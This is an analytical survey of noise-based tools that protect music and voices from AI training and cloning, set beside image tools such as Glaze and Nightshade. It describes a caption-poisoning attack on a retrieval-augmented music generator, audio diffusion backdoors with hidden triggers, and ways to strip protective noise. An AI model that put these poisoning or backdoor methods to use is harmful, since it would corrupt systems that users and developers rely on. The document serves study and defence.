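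Jordan tested Poisonify and HarmonyCloak by uploading songs to existing services. Suno extended the protected songs badly, and MusicGen crashed. This too is evasion, because Suno's model had already finished training. The test suggests that the noise hinders people who upload a song to have Suno extend it. MusicGen's crash is weaker evidence, because software can crash for reasons unrelated to how a model represents music.

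A proposal called *Music Unlearnable for MusicLDM* targets CLAP, whose audio vector MusicLDM uses as a description of each recording during training. It looks for the perturbation that moves this vector as far as possible:

$$\max_{\delta}\;\lVert \mathrm{CLAP}(x+\delta)-\mathrm{CLAP}(x)\rVert_2.$$

The procedure starts with random noise because, with no perturbation, the distance is zero and the gradient gives no useful direction. Each step changes the perturbation in the direction that increases the distance, then clips every value to a fixed limit. The proposal also calls for a limit on audible differences, but the listed steps don't enforce one, since the fixed limit would allow as much noise in a pause as in a drum solo.

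The project page gives an evaluation plan but no results. The plan sets a target of more than 0.5 for the distance between the vectors. If the vectors have length 1, as is usual for CLAP, the squared distance is $2-2\cos\varphi$, where $\varphi$ is the angle between them. A distance of 0.5 then means a cosine of 0.875, or an angle of 29 degrees, which is a fairly small shift. The plan also requires that music from a model trained on protected songs have a similarity of less than 0.3 to the original style, but nothing suggests that meeting the distance target would be enough to achieve this. Listeners must also rate the protected songs above 4 out of 5.

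Even with a large shift, MusicLDM might still learn the music. It would train on the song's latent, which contains the sound, but would connect it with the wrong description. A prompt for the artist's usual style might not produce an imitation, but another prompt might. The version of MusicLDM that finishes training on text vectors could also learn the correct connection from an accurate caption. *Music Unlearnable for MusicLDM* acknowledges that the method may not affect models that don't use CLAP, such as the standard MusicGen.

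### Can listeners hear the noise?

The added noise may be audible, although the developers of these tools generally describe it as imperceptible. Listeners often noticed the noise that WaveFuzz added to speech, and faint noise in a held piano note may bother people more than the same noise in a spoken command.

MusicShield reports user studies with 470 music professionals and enthusiasts, far more people than took part in the speech listening tests described earlier. The studies covered the tool's effectiveness and usability, whether the sound was tolerable, and opinions on AI editing. The project page doesn't report how many of the 470 compared shielded songs with the originals, or what they answered. Tolerable is also a lower standard than imperceptible, since a listener might tolerate a slight hiss that the musician would never agree to release. For HarmonyCloak, the Actuaries Institute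 writes that human listeners should hear no difference, but doesn't give the number of listeners or their scores.

In a stricter test, a listener would hear the original, the protected version, and then one of the two again, and say which it was. People who can't hear the noise would be right about half the time. In 100 trials, guessing would produce 59 or more correct answers only about 4% of the time, so a score that high would suggest the noise is audible. Musicians and sound engineers would be the best people to test, since they are the most likely to notice it.

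Software can't yet replace these tests. *Training a Perceptual Model for Evaluating Auditory Similarity in Music Adversarial Attack* (2025) notes that no experiment has confirmed that existing similarity measures work for this kind of perturbation. Barnett and colleagues also think that a method audio workers would accept still needs to be developed.

### One artist among millions of songs

HarmonyCloak's demonstration and MusicShield's training test both used only protected music for training. No known experiment shows how either tool performs when a model trains on a mixture of protected and unprotected tracks, which is the situation nearly every musician is in.

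FMA-small contains about 67 hours of music. The twelve-track album from the earlier example lasts about 41 minutes, which is 1% of FMA-small but only 0.00018% of the 382,000 hours listed in Suno's code. If HarmonyCloak works as intended, a model trained on a collection that includes the album learns almost nothing from it and learns normally from everything else, so it should make music about as well as if the developer had never found the album. The model in the demonstration produced noise because it had no other music to learn from, so its failure doesn't suggest that one artist could damage a large generator.

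Damaging a model would take many musicians acting together. According to MusicRadar, the tool Poison Pill is meant to protect 20% of independent music and so get AI companies to negotiate. That would be less than 20% of all the music a company trains on, since it leaves out the major labels and any copies the company already has. The strategy also needs noise that harms the model. If the noise only kept the model from learning anything from the protected songs, the company would lose those songs, but the rest of its data would be as useful as before.

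For an artist who only wants to prevent imitation, it may not matter if protected clips are a small share of the training data. Suppose a developer trains on a batch of 1,000 clips, one of them protected. If the noise raises the probability of the correct token from 0.2 to 0.95, the size of the gradient on that token's score falls from 0.8 to 0.05. The clip then has about one sixteenth of its normal influence, whatever is in the other 999. But the 0.95 was measured on a surrogate, the model used to design the noise. If the noise raises the probability in the developer's model only to 0.3, the gradient falls only to 0.7, and the clip keeps almost 90% of its influence.

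When every clip in a dataset contains the noise, the model can learn to rely on it, so the noise can succeed even if it works poorly at first. Protecting a single album would put the noise in only about 240 clips, while the model would learn from millions of clean clips to predict music from its musical features. HarmonyCloak's noise also differs from song to song, so even those 240 clips may have no common pattern to learn. The published tests therefore probably overestimate how well the noise would protect a single artist.

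Research on other kinds of data gives little help. Epple and colleagues varied the share of marked clips, but they studied watermarks, which succeed when the model learns them, whereas protection should stop the model from learning the music. Li and colleagues describe a method that users can apply even if only a small fraction of them do so, but it is designed for text classification and question answering, where a simple pattern can stand in for a label.

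A direct test would compare three models that differ only in whether they trained on an artist's original songs, protected versions of those songs, or neither. *The Name-Free Gap* (Nagarajan and Dong, 2025) offers a way to measure imitation. For each of two artists, it compares fifteen reference excerpts with a generator's output for ordinary prompts, prompts with the artist's name, and prompts that describe the style without the name. It uses the same random seeds for each kind of prompt so that differences would come from the wording. The artist's name had the strongest effect, but the paper concludes that blocking names may not fully prevent imitation.

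Suppose the outputs have an average similarity to the artist of 0.60 when the model is trained on the unprotected songs, 0.45 when it is trained on the protected songs, and 0.40 when the songs are omitted. Omitting the songs lowers the similarity by 0.20 and protecting them lowers it by 0.15, so the noise achieves 75% of the reduction that omission would. The third model is essential because a generator can learn much of a style from similar artists. Without it, a researcher might fault the noise for failing to stop imitation that no protection of these songs could have prevented.

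The existing tests are more relevant when someone fine-tunes an open model on one artist's catalogue to imitate their music. The artist's songs may then be the whole training set, as in the experiments, so a musician who has protected every release could hope for a similar effect.

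## Can false captions steer a text-to-music system?

Text-to-music systems depend on words as well as sound, so an attacker could falsify the captions without changing any recordings. During training, the generator learns from captions which sounds go with which words. Some systems also search a database of captions whenever a user makes a request, to add detail to the prompt.

A false caption in the training data is only one of many that shape the model's parameters, but if the attack succeeds, the developer may have to retrain the model to undo the damage. A false caption in a reference database doesn't change the parameters. It can affect the next request, but only if the system retrieves it, and the effect ends when the developer deletes it.

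### How a system looks up captions

Many people ask for music by its purpose. A request for "calm music for studying" doesn't mention tempo or instruments, but the captions that generators learn from are full of such details. Retrieval-augmented generation tries to add these details to the request. The system converts the request into a vector, finds the captions with the most similar vectors, and uses them to expand the prompt. Some systems append the captions, and others have a language model rewrite the request in more technical terms.

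In *Mental Damage*, Wen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) attacked a system of this kind. In their scenario, the attacker can only publish captioned music where the developer will collect it. The attacker can't see the database, retrieval model or generator, and can't change what the user types.

A false caption has to resemble the request closely enough for the system to retrieve it, but it also has to lead the generator away from what the user wants. Adding the word "rock" to a caption about calm study music would make the caption less similar to the request, and the system might no longer retrieve it. Wen and colleagues therefore build each false caption $c$ from two parts,

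$$c = a(q)\,\Vert\,d(t),$$

where $a(q)$ keeps words that match the request $q$, $d(t)$ describes sounds typical of the attacker's target $t$, and $\Vert$ joins the two texts. The attacker's aim is

$$\max_{c}\; R(c;q)+\lambda\, S(c;t).$$

Here $R$ measures how readily the system retrieves the caption for that request, $S$ measures how strongly the caption steers the music towards the target, and $\lambda$ sets the balance between them. The best target has the opposite purpose to the request but a similar sound. If the request is for study music, horror film music is a better target than rock because, like study music, it can be slow and sparse, with long held notes.

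In one example, the user asks for something very slow and simple to help their mind shut down before sleep. The attacker's target is "ritualistic dark drone ambient", which has the same slow tempo, low pitch and lack of movement. One of the five false captions starts with slow, simple, steady tones for sleep, then adds detuned layers that beat slowly against each other. Three more contain the words "slow" and "simple". The last describes a dense cluster of low drones with a persistent rumble and never mentions sleep, so even in this example not all the captions follow the two-part design.

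Wen and colleagues used Claude Sonnet 4.6, a language model from Anthropic, to choose the targets and write the false captions. They report no values for $R$ or $S$, so the formula describes the attacker's goal, not a calculation used to produce the captions.

### Fifty requests

The reference database was MusicCaps, a public set of 5,521 music clips with captions. CLAP compared each request with the captions, and MusicGen-small, the smallest MusicGen model, generated the music. The researchers picked 50 categories of harmless use, wrote one request for each, and prepared five false captions per request, or 250 in total. They then used CLAP again to measure how well the music matched the request and the attacker's target. These are the average results before and after poisoning:

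| Captions retrieved | False captions among them | Similarity to the request | Similarity to the target |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 2.9 | 0.33 → 0.28 | 0.28 → 0.48 |
| 5 (default) | 4.5 | 0.31 → 0.27 | 0.25 → 0.45 |
| 10 | 4.7 | 0.29 → 0.30 | 0.21 → 0.41 |

In the default setting, about 91% of the retrieved captions were false, so almost all the text the generator received came from the attacker. In the sleep example, the five false captions total 122 words, and the user's request has 15. If the system appended all five to the request, the attacker would have written 89% of the prompt. The change in the music is therefore unsurprising, and the result mainly shows that the attacker can get false captions retrieved.

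The test with ten captions is more informative about steering. Genuine captions made up slightly more than half of those retrieved, yet similarity to the target still rose by 0.20, as much as in the other two settings. A developer therefore can't assume that retrieving a few more captions will weaken the attack. The false captions may have had so much influence because all five describe much the same sound, while the genuine ones probably vary.

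Several features of the experiment made retrieval easy. The attacker knew the exact request and wrote captions for it, and Wen and colleagues did not test other wordings. A person who typed "help me nod off" might get fewer of the false captions. The genuine captions in MusicCaps mostly describe sounds, so few would match a request about a purpose as closely as a false caption that repeats the request's words. The database is also small. Adding thousands of genuine captions about sleep music might displace the false ones, but adding even a million about dance music wouldn't, because the system retrieves only the nearest matches.

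The scores don't establish Wen and colleagues' claim that the attack leaves the music's match with the user's request largely unchanged, which would make the attack hard to notice. After the attack, the music's similarity to the request was 0.27, but before the attack, the music already had a similarity of 0.25 to a target that nobody had steered it towards. Scores for different texts aren't strictly comparable, but if 0.25 counts as a poor match, 0.27 is weak evidence of a good one. To interpret the 0.27, we would need scores for clearly unsuitable music, such as fast rock, against the same requests.

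The study also includes no listening test, despite its title. CLAP can measure how closely a clip matches the phrase "dark drone", but not whether it would frighten someone or keep them awake. The attack uses targets chosen to sound like the requested music, and some people fall asleep to drone music by choice. Several of the false captions in the sleep example could pass as accurate descriptions of sleep music.

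Wen and colleagues argue that detailed descriptions of sound steer the generator better than a plain label such as "spooky". But they also report no results for captions with plain labels, so the detailed wording may not be necessary. They don't say whether their system appended the captions or had a language model rewrite the prompt. A rewriting model might drop details that don't suit sleep music, or make them more prominent.

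The attacker would also need to be able to add captions to the database. MusicCaps is a finished collection, so a developer who uses only an untampered copy of it isn't exposed to this attack, but one who keeps adding captions from the web could be. It is unclear whether any commercial generator looks up captions in a database that strangers can add to.

Wen and colleagues recommend stricter checks on what enters the database but don't test any defence. One possible check is to compare each caption with its recording. The attack needs only text, because the system matches requests with captions and ignores the recordings, so an attacker might attach a false caption to an unrelated song, and this check could catch the mismatch. It might miss a false caption attached to a real piece of dark drone music, because most of the caption would be true.

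Some sound generators retrieve recordings as well as captions and use them as examples. An attacker could try to poison those recordings too, but no known study has tested this on an audio generator.

### Has anyone poisoned a generator's training data?

No known experiment has trained a text-to-music or text-to-audio model on false captions and measured the effect. The audio backdoors that Krčo and colleagues review affect models that take speech or other sound as input, not models that generate music. Image generators have received more attention. According to *Towards Human-Imperceptible Backdoor Attacks on Text-to-Image Diffusion Models*, most existing backdoors in image generators depend on training images paired with mismatched captions. *Nightshade* (2023) corrupts the images a model generates for particular prompts.

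The closest experiments on audio generators alter the sound and were designed to prove ownership. In one watermarking study, Epple and colleagues fine-tuned MusicGen on clips with added tones and left the captions unchanged. The result amounts to a weak backdoor in which the opening of a clip, with its tone, is the trigger and the model's continuation is the response.

Their score is the probability that a random clip from the marked model gets a higher reading from the watermark detector than one from the clean model, so 0.5 means no difference. The score was 0.78 with a 440-hertz tone in half of the training clips, 0.68 with the tone in a tenth of them, and still above chance with it in 1%, or about 43 clips. When the opening contained an 880-hertz tone instead, the score was 0.51, which shows that the model had learned the 440-hertz tone in particular.

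In a variation closer to an ordinary backdoor, the tone in the training clips switched from 440 to 880 hertz after five seconds. The researchers then gave the model an opening with only the first tone to test whether it would produce the second. The score was only 0.57 with one continuation per opening, but rose to 0.73 when they generated 20 with each model and kept the one with the strongest second tone. The model had learned the switch but seldom made it, and an attacker would want a trigger that works nearly every time.

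The marked models scored about as well as the clean one on two standard measures of music quality, even when half of the training clips contained an audible tone. With only 50 test clips, the measures could easily have missed a small loss. Still, the result does not support the idea that a simple added sound would make a generator worse overall.

Cao, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Invisible Watermarking for Audio Generation Diffusion Models*, planted a stronger backdoor in a diffusion model that generates the spoken digits from zero to nine. A developer could use it to prove ownership of a copied model. The trigger goes into the noise from which the model starts generating. In the notation used earlier for diffusion, with $h_0$ as the clean spectrogram, Cao and colleagues mixed the spectrogram of a trigger sound $\delta$ into the random noise $\varepsilon$ for half of the training inputs:

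$$h_t=\alpha_t h_0+\sigma_t\big((1-\gamma)\,\delta+\gamma\,\varepsilon\big).$$

A value of $\gamma$ near 1 makes the trigger faint. The model learned to recover the word "six" from noise containing the trigger and to generate any of the ten digits from ordinary noise. The triggers included a 10-hertz tone, a crackling fire and a picture of Hello Kitty.

The model generated the word "six" in 79% to 86% of triggered attempts, depending on the trigger and the method of generation. If it generated all ten digits equally often, "six" would come up about 10% of the time without a trigger. The success rate fell to about 60% when the chosen word was "backward", which the model didn't otherwise generate. With spectrograms of 256 by 256 points instead of 64 by 64, the backdoor succeeded less than 3% of the time. The researchers had too little computing power to train that version with batches of more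 than two examples, so the failure may not be due to the higher resolution.

This shows that an audio diffusion model can learn a backdoor, but someone who only uploads songs couldn't plant this one. The method changes how the developer adds noise during training, and an attacker must control the starting noise to activate the trigger. A user of a text-to-music service normally controls only the prompt.

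Testing false training captions directly would take little computing time. Epple and colleagues fine-tuned each of their models in about 25 minutes on two graphics processors. With the same set-up, a researcher could add an invented phrase to the captions of 43 drone recordings and check whether the phrase later makes MusicGen produce drones. In a harder test, the researcher would caption the recordings as sleep music instead. Correctly captioned sleep music would counteract the false examples, so the attacker would probably need many more of them. Both tests would need a comparison model trained on the same recordings with accurate captions, because adding 43 drone recordings could change the model's output even without false captions.

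Even a successful test would provide little evidence that the attack works against developers who replace uploaded descriptions with software-written captions, because replacing the original caption also removes the invented phrase.

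## Do protective perturbations stop the cloning of speaking and singing voices?

There are two ways to clone a voice. The quicker way is to give a short recording of the person to a trained model, which can then read any text aloud in that voice. This doesn't change the model's parameters, so a perturbation in the recording is an evasion attack. The slower way is to fine-tune a model on many recordings of the person. A perturbation in those recordings is poisoning because the model trains on them.

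Cloning a voice takes little recorded speech, whether the model works from a short sample or is fine-tuned on the voice. *RVCBench* (Jin, Liao and colleagues, 2026) compared 18 open voice-cloning models and found that clones improved quickly as the sample grew from a few seconds to about 8 to 12 seconds, and little after that. *SafeSpeech* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025), which presents a tool for protecting voices against fine-tuning, reports that fine-tuning the latest models takes a few minutes of speech. It also notes that fine-tuning can produce a better copy, and that some models can't clone a voice any other way.

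A perturbation that works in one case may fail in the other, because fine-tuning changes the model that it has to mislead.

### Moving the speaker's vector

A model that clones a voice from a short sample usually has an encoder that turns the sample into a vector describing the voice. Recordings of the same person give similar vectors. The rest of the model generates speech to match the vector, so a perturbation that moves the vector changes the cloned voice.

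AntiFake, a tool from 2023, works this way. As Zhang and colleagues describe it, the tool picks another speaker whose voice is very unlike the user's. It then looks for a small perturbation $\delta$ that brings the vector of the user's recording $x$ close to that of the other speaker's recording $z$. With $E$ for the encoder, one way to write this is

$$\max_{\delta}\;\cos\big(E(x+\delta),\,E(z)\big).$$

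The protected recording still sounds like the user to listeners, but a clone made from it should sound like someone else. An older tool, AttackVC, similarly tries to make the clone sound like a randomly chosen speaker of the opposite sex. Zhang and colleagues object that the clone can still be clear, natural speech, which a fraudster could use to hide their own identity.

### Protecting a singer

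Singing voice conversion takes the lyrics and melody from a source recording and the voice from a few recordings of a target singer. A released song can serve as either input. A fan could sing a song and convert it to a star's voice, or convert the star's hit to another singer's voice. *SongBsAb* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) presents a perturbation designed for both uses.

Conversion models typically use one encoder for the singer's identity, one for the lyrics and one for the pitch. SongBsAb attacks the first two. It moves the identity vector away from the singer's own and towards that of the least similar singer of the opposite sex in a reference collection. It also pulls the lyric features towards those of ten recordings with different lyrics.

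Listeners expect more of a song than of a voice message, but a song also offers more sound to hide noise behind. SongBsAb estimates two masking limits for each moment $t$ and frequency $k$, one from the voice and one from the backing track, and uses the higher:

$$\theta(t,k)=\max\{\theta_{\text{voice}}(t,k),\,\theta_{\text{backing}}(t,k)\}.$$

The optimisation penalises only the part of the perturbation above this limit, so a cymbal can hide noise at frequencies where the voice is weak. The cloner removes the backing track before converting the voice, so the cymbal no longer masks the noise, which should remain in the voice.

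That last step is less certain for ordinary releases. In the experiments, the voice and the backing track were in separate channels, and the same recording of "Amazing Grace" accompanied every voice. Someone cloning a voice from a normal stereo mix needs software to extract the vocals, which might remove some of the protective noise along with the instruments. Chen and colleagues tested compression and noise removal, among other attacks, but not this extraction.

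The tool's user also doesn't know which encoders the cloner's model contains. SongBsAb can average its losses over an ensemble of encoders, so that the perturbation doesn't depend on the quirks of one and transfers better to other models. Chen and colleagues tried this with eight identity encoders and five lyric encoders, none of which were part of the conversion models they targeted. They also favoured perturbations whose effect in one short frame depends little on the noise in other frames. Each method improved transfer, and the two together worked best.

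The main results assume that the user knows the encoders. Chen and colleagues tested four models that convert a voice from a few recordings, using 2,000 singer-song pairs each in Chinese and English. A conversion counted as successful if it resembled the target singer closely enough and kept the lyrics about as well as an average unprotected conversion. SongBsAb reduced success by 97% to 99%, compared with 68% to 79% for AntiFake. These percentages are probably shares of the conversions that succeeded without protection. The paper's formula defines them as shares of all attempts, but that would require nearly every unprotected conversion to have a better-than-average lyric error rate.

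The headline figure also assumes that both inputs are protected. A fan who sings the source part himself only has to overcome the identity protection, which reduced success by 80% to 89%. AntiFake achieved 66% to 79% on this measure, so SongBsAb's lead is smaller when only the star's voice is protected. SongBsAb has a larger advantage in garbling lyrics, which AntiFake was not designed to do.

Listening tests with 120 people each support the automatic scores. When listeners compared an unprotected conversion with the real singer, they said the singers were different in about 39% of answers. This rose to 97% with SongBsAb, and to 91% when SongBsAb did not have access to the conversion model's own encoder. The lyric protection transferred less well. Listeners judged the words unclear or at least partly different in 71% of answers with known encoders, but in only 56% with unknown ones.

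The noise had 2.5% to 5% of the amplitude of the whole song, so its amplitude relative to the voice alone was higher. Fewer people described the protected songs as clean than described the originals that way, but most answers reported no effect on enjoyment.

The fifth model, StarGANv2, needs fine-tuning for each new singer. SongBsAb stopped nearly all of StarGANv2's conversions of English songs. But Chen and colleagues don't state whether they fine-tuned the model on protected recordings, so the result may show only that the perturbation misled it after training.

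### Speech that a model can't learn from

SafeSpeech is meant for the poisoning case, and Zhang and colleagues call it a special kind of clean-label poisoning. It builds on error-minimising noise, which HiddenSpeaker applied to speaker recognition.

Text-to-speech models are harder to target than classifiers because they minimise several losses at once. BERT-VITS2, the surrogate, has eight losses for its generator alone. One, for the duration of sounds, depends only on the text, so no change to the audio can lower it. Other models use different losses. Zhang and colleagues therefore chose one quantity computable for any model, the difference between the mel spectrograms of the protected recording and the speech the surrogate generates. This also cut the time to protect one sample from 10.3 to 4.0 seconds.

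A clone could still pronounce some words after training on such recordings, so Zhang and colleagues added a term that pushes the surrogate's output towards random noise. The full objective is

$$\min_{\delta}\; L_{\text{mel}}+\beta L_{\text{noise}}+\alpha L_{\text{perception}},$$

where the last term penalises audible changes, and $\alpha$ and $\beta$ set the balance. The surrogate's parameters stay fixed while the perturbation changes.

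They then fine-tuned BERT-VITS2 and four other models on one speaker's protected recordings from LibriTTS, a collection of read English speech. Similarity is the cosine between the speaker vectors of real and cloned speech, and Zhang and colleagues count anything above 0.25 as a successful clone. The word error rate, which can exceed 100%, shows how clearly the clone speaks. The ranges cover the five models:

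| Recordings used for fine-tuning | Word error rate | Similarity to the speaker |
|---|---|---|
| Clean | 20–31% | 0.47–0.67 |
| With random noise | 24–50% | 0.31–0.49 |
| Protected by AttackVC | 20–63% | 0.29–0.64 |
| Protected by AntiFake | 43–98% | 0.09–0.25 |
| Protected by SafeSpeech | 58–102% | −0.01–0.20 |

SafeSpeech did much better than random noise, even on the four models it hadn't used as a surrogate. Zhang and colleagues also claim that the earlier tools can't withstand fine-tuning. Their results support this for AttackVC but not for AntiFake, which kept the similarity below 0.25 on four of the five models and at 0.254 on the other.

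The SafeSpeech figures also appear to come from a version without the penalty for audible changes. With the penalty, the word error rate on BERT-VITS2 fell from 99.6% to 84.7%, and the similarity rose from 0.204 to 0.223. The signal-to-noise ratio was then about 18 dB, so the noise had roughly an eighth of the speech's amplitude. Protection was weaker on CMU ARCTIC, a dataset of short sentences spoken by several speakers. One model, StyleTTS 2, still produced fairly clear speech there, with a word error rate of 17% and a similarity of 0.27.

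Eighty people rated the quality of clones at 4.68 out of 5 when the training recordings were clean and 1.07 when SafeSpeech had protected them. Nearly all of them recognised the speaker in the protected recordings, but they rated the naturalness of those recordings at only 3.19, which may be acceptable for a social media video but not for an album.

The same noise also worked as evasion against models that were already trained. When Zhang and colleagues gave protected samples to five such models, similarity fell from 0.885 to 0.094 on F5-TTS and stayed above the threshold only on FishSpeech, at 0.301. RVCBench provides some independent support. Jin and colleagues tested SafeSpeech and two other tools, Enkidu and POP, on trained models and found that protective perturbations substantially reduced cloning performance. Ordinary background noise did so too, so a comparison with random noise is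 essential.

*SceneGuard* (2025) adds audible background noise that suits the scene of the recording, adjusting its timing and volume. Software still transcribed the protected speech with a word error rate of 3.6%. After fine-tuning, the reported effect was large, at 2.18 standard deviations, but this measure alone doesn't show whether a clone could still fool a listener. Café noise might go unnoticed in a podcast, but it would be out of place in a singer's studio recording.

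### Noise in the harmonics

A cloner who suspects that recordings are protected can try to remove the perturbations before cloning the voice. Liu, Dong and colleagues (2026) argue in *SpeechShield* that earlier tools are vulnerable to this because they leave the voice's harmonics largely intact. Harmonics are the regularly spaced frequencies that give a voice much of its character, and noise-removal software can use them to reconstruct the speech.

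SpeechShield concentrates its noise in and between the lower harmonics. One of its losses uses spectral flatness, the geometric mean of the strengths at different frequencies divided by their ordinary mean. Two frequencies with strengths of 9 and 1 have a geometric mean of 3 and an ordinary mean of 5, so the flatness is 0.6. If both strengths are 5, the flatness is 1. Raising the flatness fills the gaps between harmonics, which makes it harder for the software to tell voice from noise.

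Liu and colleagues fine-tuned the same five models as Zhang and colleagues. On LibriTTS, clones made from recordings protected by SpeechShield had an average similarity of 0.09 and a word error rate of 97%, compared with 0.24 and 80% for SafeSpeech when it included its penalty for audible changes.

This protection greatly reduces sound quality. The signal-to-noise ratio was about −2.5 dB, which means the added signal was a third larger in amplitude than the voice. SpeechShield passes the recording through a codec-like network, so some of the difference may be reconstruction error that listeners wouldn't hear as noise. But an automatic naturalness score was only 2.12, compared with 3.23 for speech with random noise, and the paper reports no listening test.

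#### Is it thirteen times faster?

Protection for live speech must be fast, so SpeechShield learns a general perturbation for a speaker in advance and then adapts it to each new clip in a few steps. It also works on a compressed version of the sound, which leaves fewer numbers to adjust.

Liu and colleagues claim that this makes SpeechShield up to 13 times as fast as SafeSpeech, but by their measured times it is about 8 to 12 times as fast as SafeSpeech and AntiFake. The larger figure may refer to optimisation steps, since SafeSpeech needed 160 for the longest clips and SpeechShield needed 12. SpeechShield processed clips in 40% to 56% of their playing time, while the other two took more than three times the playing time. These figures exclude the time spent learning the general perturbation, which requires earlier recordings of the speaker.

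#### Tests under attack

Liu and colleagues cleaned protected recordings with five neural noise-removal systems, then fine-tuned BERT-VITS2 on the cleaned audio. With SpeechShield, the similarity ranged from 0.11 to 0.27 and exceeded the 0.25 threshold for only one system. It ranged from 0.28 to 0.39 with SafeSpeech and from 0.39 to 0.51 with AntiFake, so by this standard both failed against all five systems. SafeSpeech's own paper reports a similar result, 0.284, for one of these systems, DEMUCS. Part of SpeechShield's advantage may come from its much stronger noise.

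MP3 compression, resampling and speed changes had little effect on SpeechShield, but adding unprotected speakers to the training data had more. When Liu and colleagues trained one model on a protected speaker and four unprotected ones, the protected speaker's similarity score rose from 0.13 to 0.24, just under the threshold. The other four speakers scored 0.81 or above, so the noise did not stop the model from cloning them.

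SpeechShield's main weakness was cloning from a single sample. Seed-VC, a voice conversion model, still achieved an average similarity of 0.79 over ten trials. Liu and colleagues explain that such models average the voice over time, whereas SpeechShield disrupts individual frames. When they added a loss that moved the speaker's vector, much as AntiFake does, the similarity fell to 0.19. A voice owner can't know which method a cloner will use, so a practical tool needs to work against both.

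### Voices and whole pieces of music

The evidence is better for voices than for whole pieces of music, partly because the voice experiments come closer to real use. Someone copying a voice may fine-tune a model on that person's recordings alone, as in SafeSpeech's main test. The tests of HarmonyCloak and MusicShield also used only protected recordings, but this is unrealistic for a commercial music generator.

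However, a single unprotected clip can defeat the protection, because a cloner needs so little material. A singer with a long catalogue, or anyone who has given a radio interview, has already released ten seconds of unprotected audio. Chen and colleagues report that SongBsAb still disguises a singer when only a small share of the target recordings is protected. This helps when a cloner mixes protected songs with older, unprotected ones, but not when the cloner uses only the older songs.

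Success is also easier to measure for voices. Researchers can check whether a clone matches the person's voice and whether its words are clear, although similarity scores from different encoders aren't directly comparable. Neither check works for an instrumental piece, so researchers would have to decide how closely an imitation may resemble an artist's harmony, rhythm and arrangement, much of which other artists share.

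These tools also have a more specific target in a voice, because models that clone from a sample often condense the speaker's identity into one vector. A perturbation can change that vector a lot while barely changing how the recording sounds. Melody seems to leave less room for changes that listeners would barely notice. Chen and colleagues tried to protect it by disrupting the pitch features that conversion models use, but large changes to those features also changed the tune people heard.

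## How much of the research on images carries over to audio?

Many methods for protecting voices and music began as methods for protecting images. HarmonyCloak's error-minimising noise is one example, and MusicShield shifts a song towards another track much as an older tool, Glaze, shifts a painting towards another style. Outside researchers have tried hard to break the image tools, but few audio tools have faced such attempts.

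### Glaze and Nightshade

By early 2023, people were fine-tuning Stable Diffusion, an open image generator, on as few as 20 pictures by one artist to imitate that artist's style. Shan, Cryan and colleagues (2023), in *Glaze*, presented a tool to make these imitations fail. It takes a painting $x$ and uses an existing model to make a version $\Omega(x,T)$ that shows the same scene in a different style $T$, such as Van Gogh's. It then looks for the perturbation $\delta$ that solves

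$$\min_{\delta}\;\lVert \Phi(x+\delta)-\Phi(\Omega(x,T))\rVert^2\quad\text{subject to}\quad |\delta|<p.$$

Here $\Phi$ is an image encoder like the one in the generator, and $p$ limits how noticeable the change to the picture may be, as estimated by software. Because both pictures show the same scene, the perturbation mostly changes features related to style.

Artists rated Glaze's protection successful about 93% of the time, compared with 5% when the imitator had unprotected pictures. They also counted the protection as successful if the imitation was just bad. The figure was still 87% when only a quarter of an artist's pictures were protected. But Shan and colleagues warned that a future technique might defeat Glaze, and that imitators could use an established artist's older, unprotected work.

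Nightshade, which several of the same researchers released later, targets the generator a company trains for general use. It corrupts what the model learns for an ordinary word, so that a request for a dog might produce a cat. The poisoner collects dog photos with captions that are clearly about dogs, then uses a public generator to make typical pictures of cats. Each dog photo gets a small perturbation that brings its features close to those of a cat picture. People still see a correctly captioned dog, but the model learns to connect "dog" with the features of a cat.

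*Nightshade* reports success with about 100 examples per concept, while a cruder attack that put dog captions on cat pictures needed 500 to 1,000. Ordinary dog photos vary so much that their effects on the model partly cancel out, while the poisoned ones all push it towards the same typical cat.

According to the paper, these numbers are low because each concept has few training examples, however large the dataset. In LAION-Aesthetic, a set of 600 million captioned images, over 92% of the nouns each appear with fewer than 240,000 images (0.04%). "Dragon" appears with 0.049%. A poisoner who targets dragons has to outweigh only the images related to dragons.

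The number of poisoned images needed still depends on the amount of clean data about the concept. In one test, it rose in proportion to the number of related clean images, at about 2% of them. A model trained from scratch on a million images had an average of 2,260 related images per concept, 2% of which is about 45. The larger models had already seen an average of 986,000 per concept, so poisoning one during training from scratch would take almost 20,000 images at the same rate. The researchers needed only about 100 because they added them to an update of 100,000 new images. If 0.04% of those images mentioned the concept, only 40 clean examples would counteract the poisoned ones.

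The most dramatic result calls for similar caution. Attacks on 250 concepts spoiled a model's output even for unrelated prompts, but a fifth of the images were poisoned, with 100 for each concept, or 25,000, alongside 100,000 clean ones.

### How other researchers broke the protection

*Adversarial Perturbations Cannot Reliably Protect Artists From Generative AI* (Hönig, Rando and colleagues, 2024) argues that artists are at a disadvantage because they have to act first. Once an artist publishes a protected picture, an imitator can keep a copy and try one method after another, including methods invented after the artist protected it. Later improvements to the protection tool can't change the copies people already have.

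The researchers tested Glaze and two similar tools, Mist and Anti-DreamBooth, but not Nightshade. For each of ten artists, they fine-tuned Stable Diffusion on 18 protected pictures. Paid online workers then compared the model's imitations with ones made from unprotected pictures. If the protection had no effect, the workers would prefer each kind about half the time.

The most effective way around the protection was to add random noise to a picture and then run it through an upscaler, a model that enlarges images and was trained to clean up noisy ones. For the median artist, people preferred the imitation made from protected pictures more than 40% of the time, whichever tool the artist had used. Glaze was also fragile when nobody tried to bypass it. With a different fine-tuning script from the one its developers used, people preferred 30% of the imitations made from Glaze-protected pictures.

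The study was small, and its judges weren't artists. Protection also varied considerably between artists, and an artist can't know beforehand how well it will work. Glaze's developers responded with version 2.1, which counters these particular attacks but can't protect pictures already online.

Hönig and colleagues extend their conclusion to audio in one sentence, without testing it on audio. Their argument that artists have to act first applies to music too, since a musician can't recall a song that a developer has downloaded. Their measurements don't carry over, because they depend on how well image upscalers remove the protective noise.

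A year later, *LightShed* (Foerster, Behrouzi and colleagues, 2025) showed that public protection tools can be used to learn how to remove the protection they add. Anyone can run such a tool on their own pictures and produce as many protected examples as they like. LightShed learns from these examples what the perturbation looks like, checks whether a new picture contains it, and removes it. It detected 99.98% of Nightshade images with no false alarms on clean ones, and a single model could recognise perturbations from several tools. By then, according to the University of Cambridge, people had downloaded Glaze and Nightshade almost nine million times in total.

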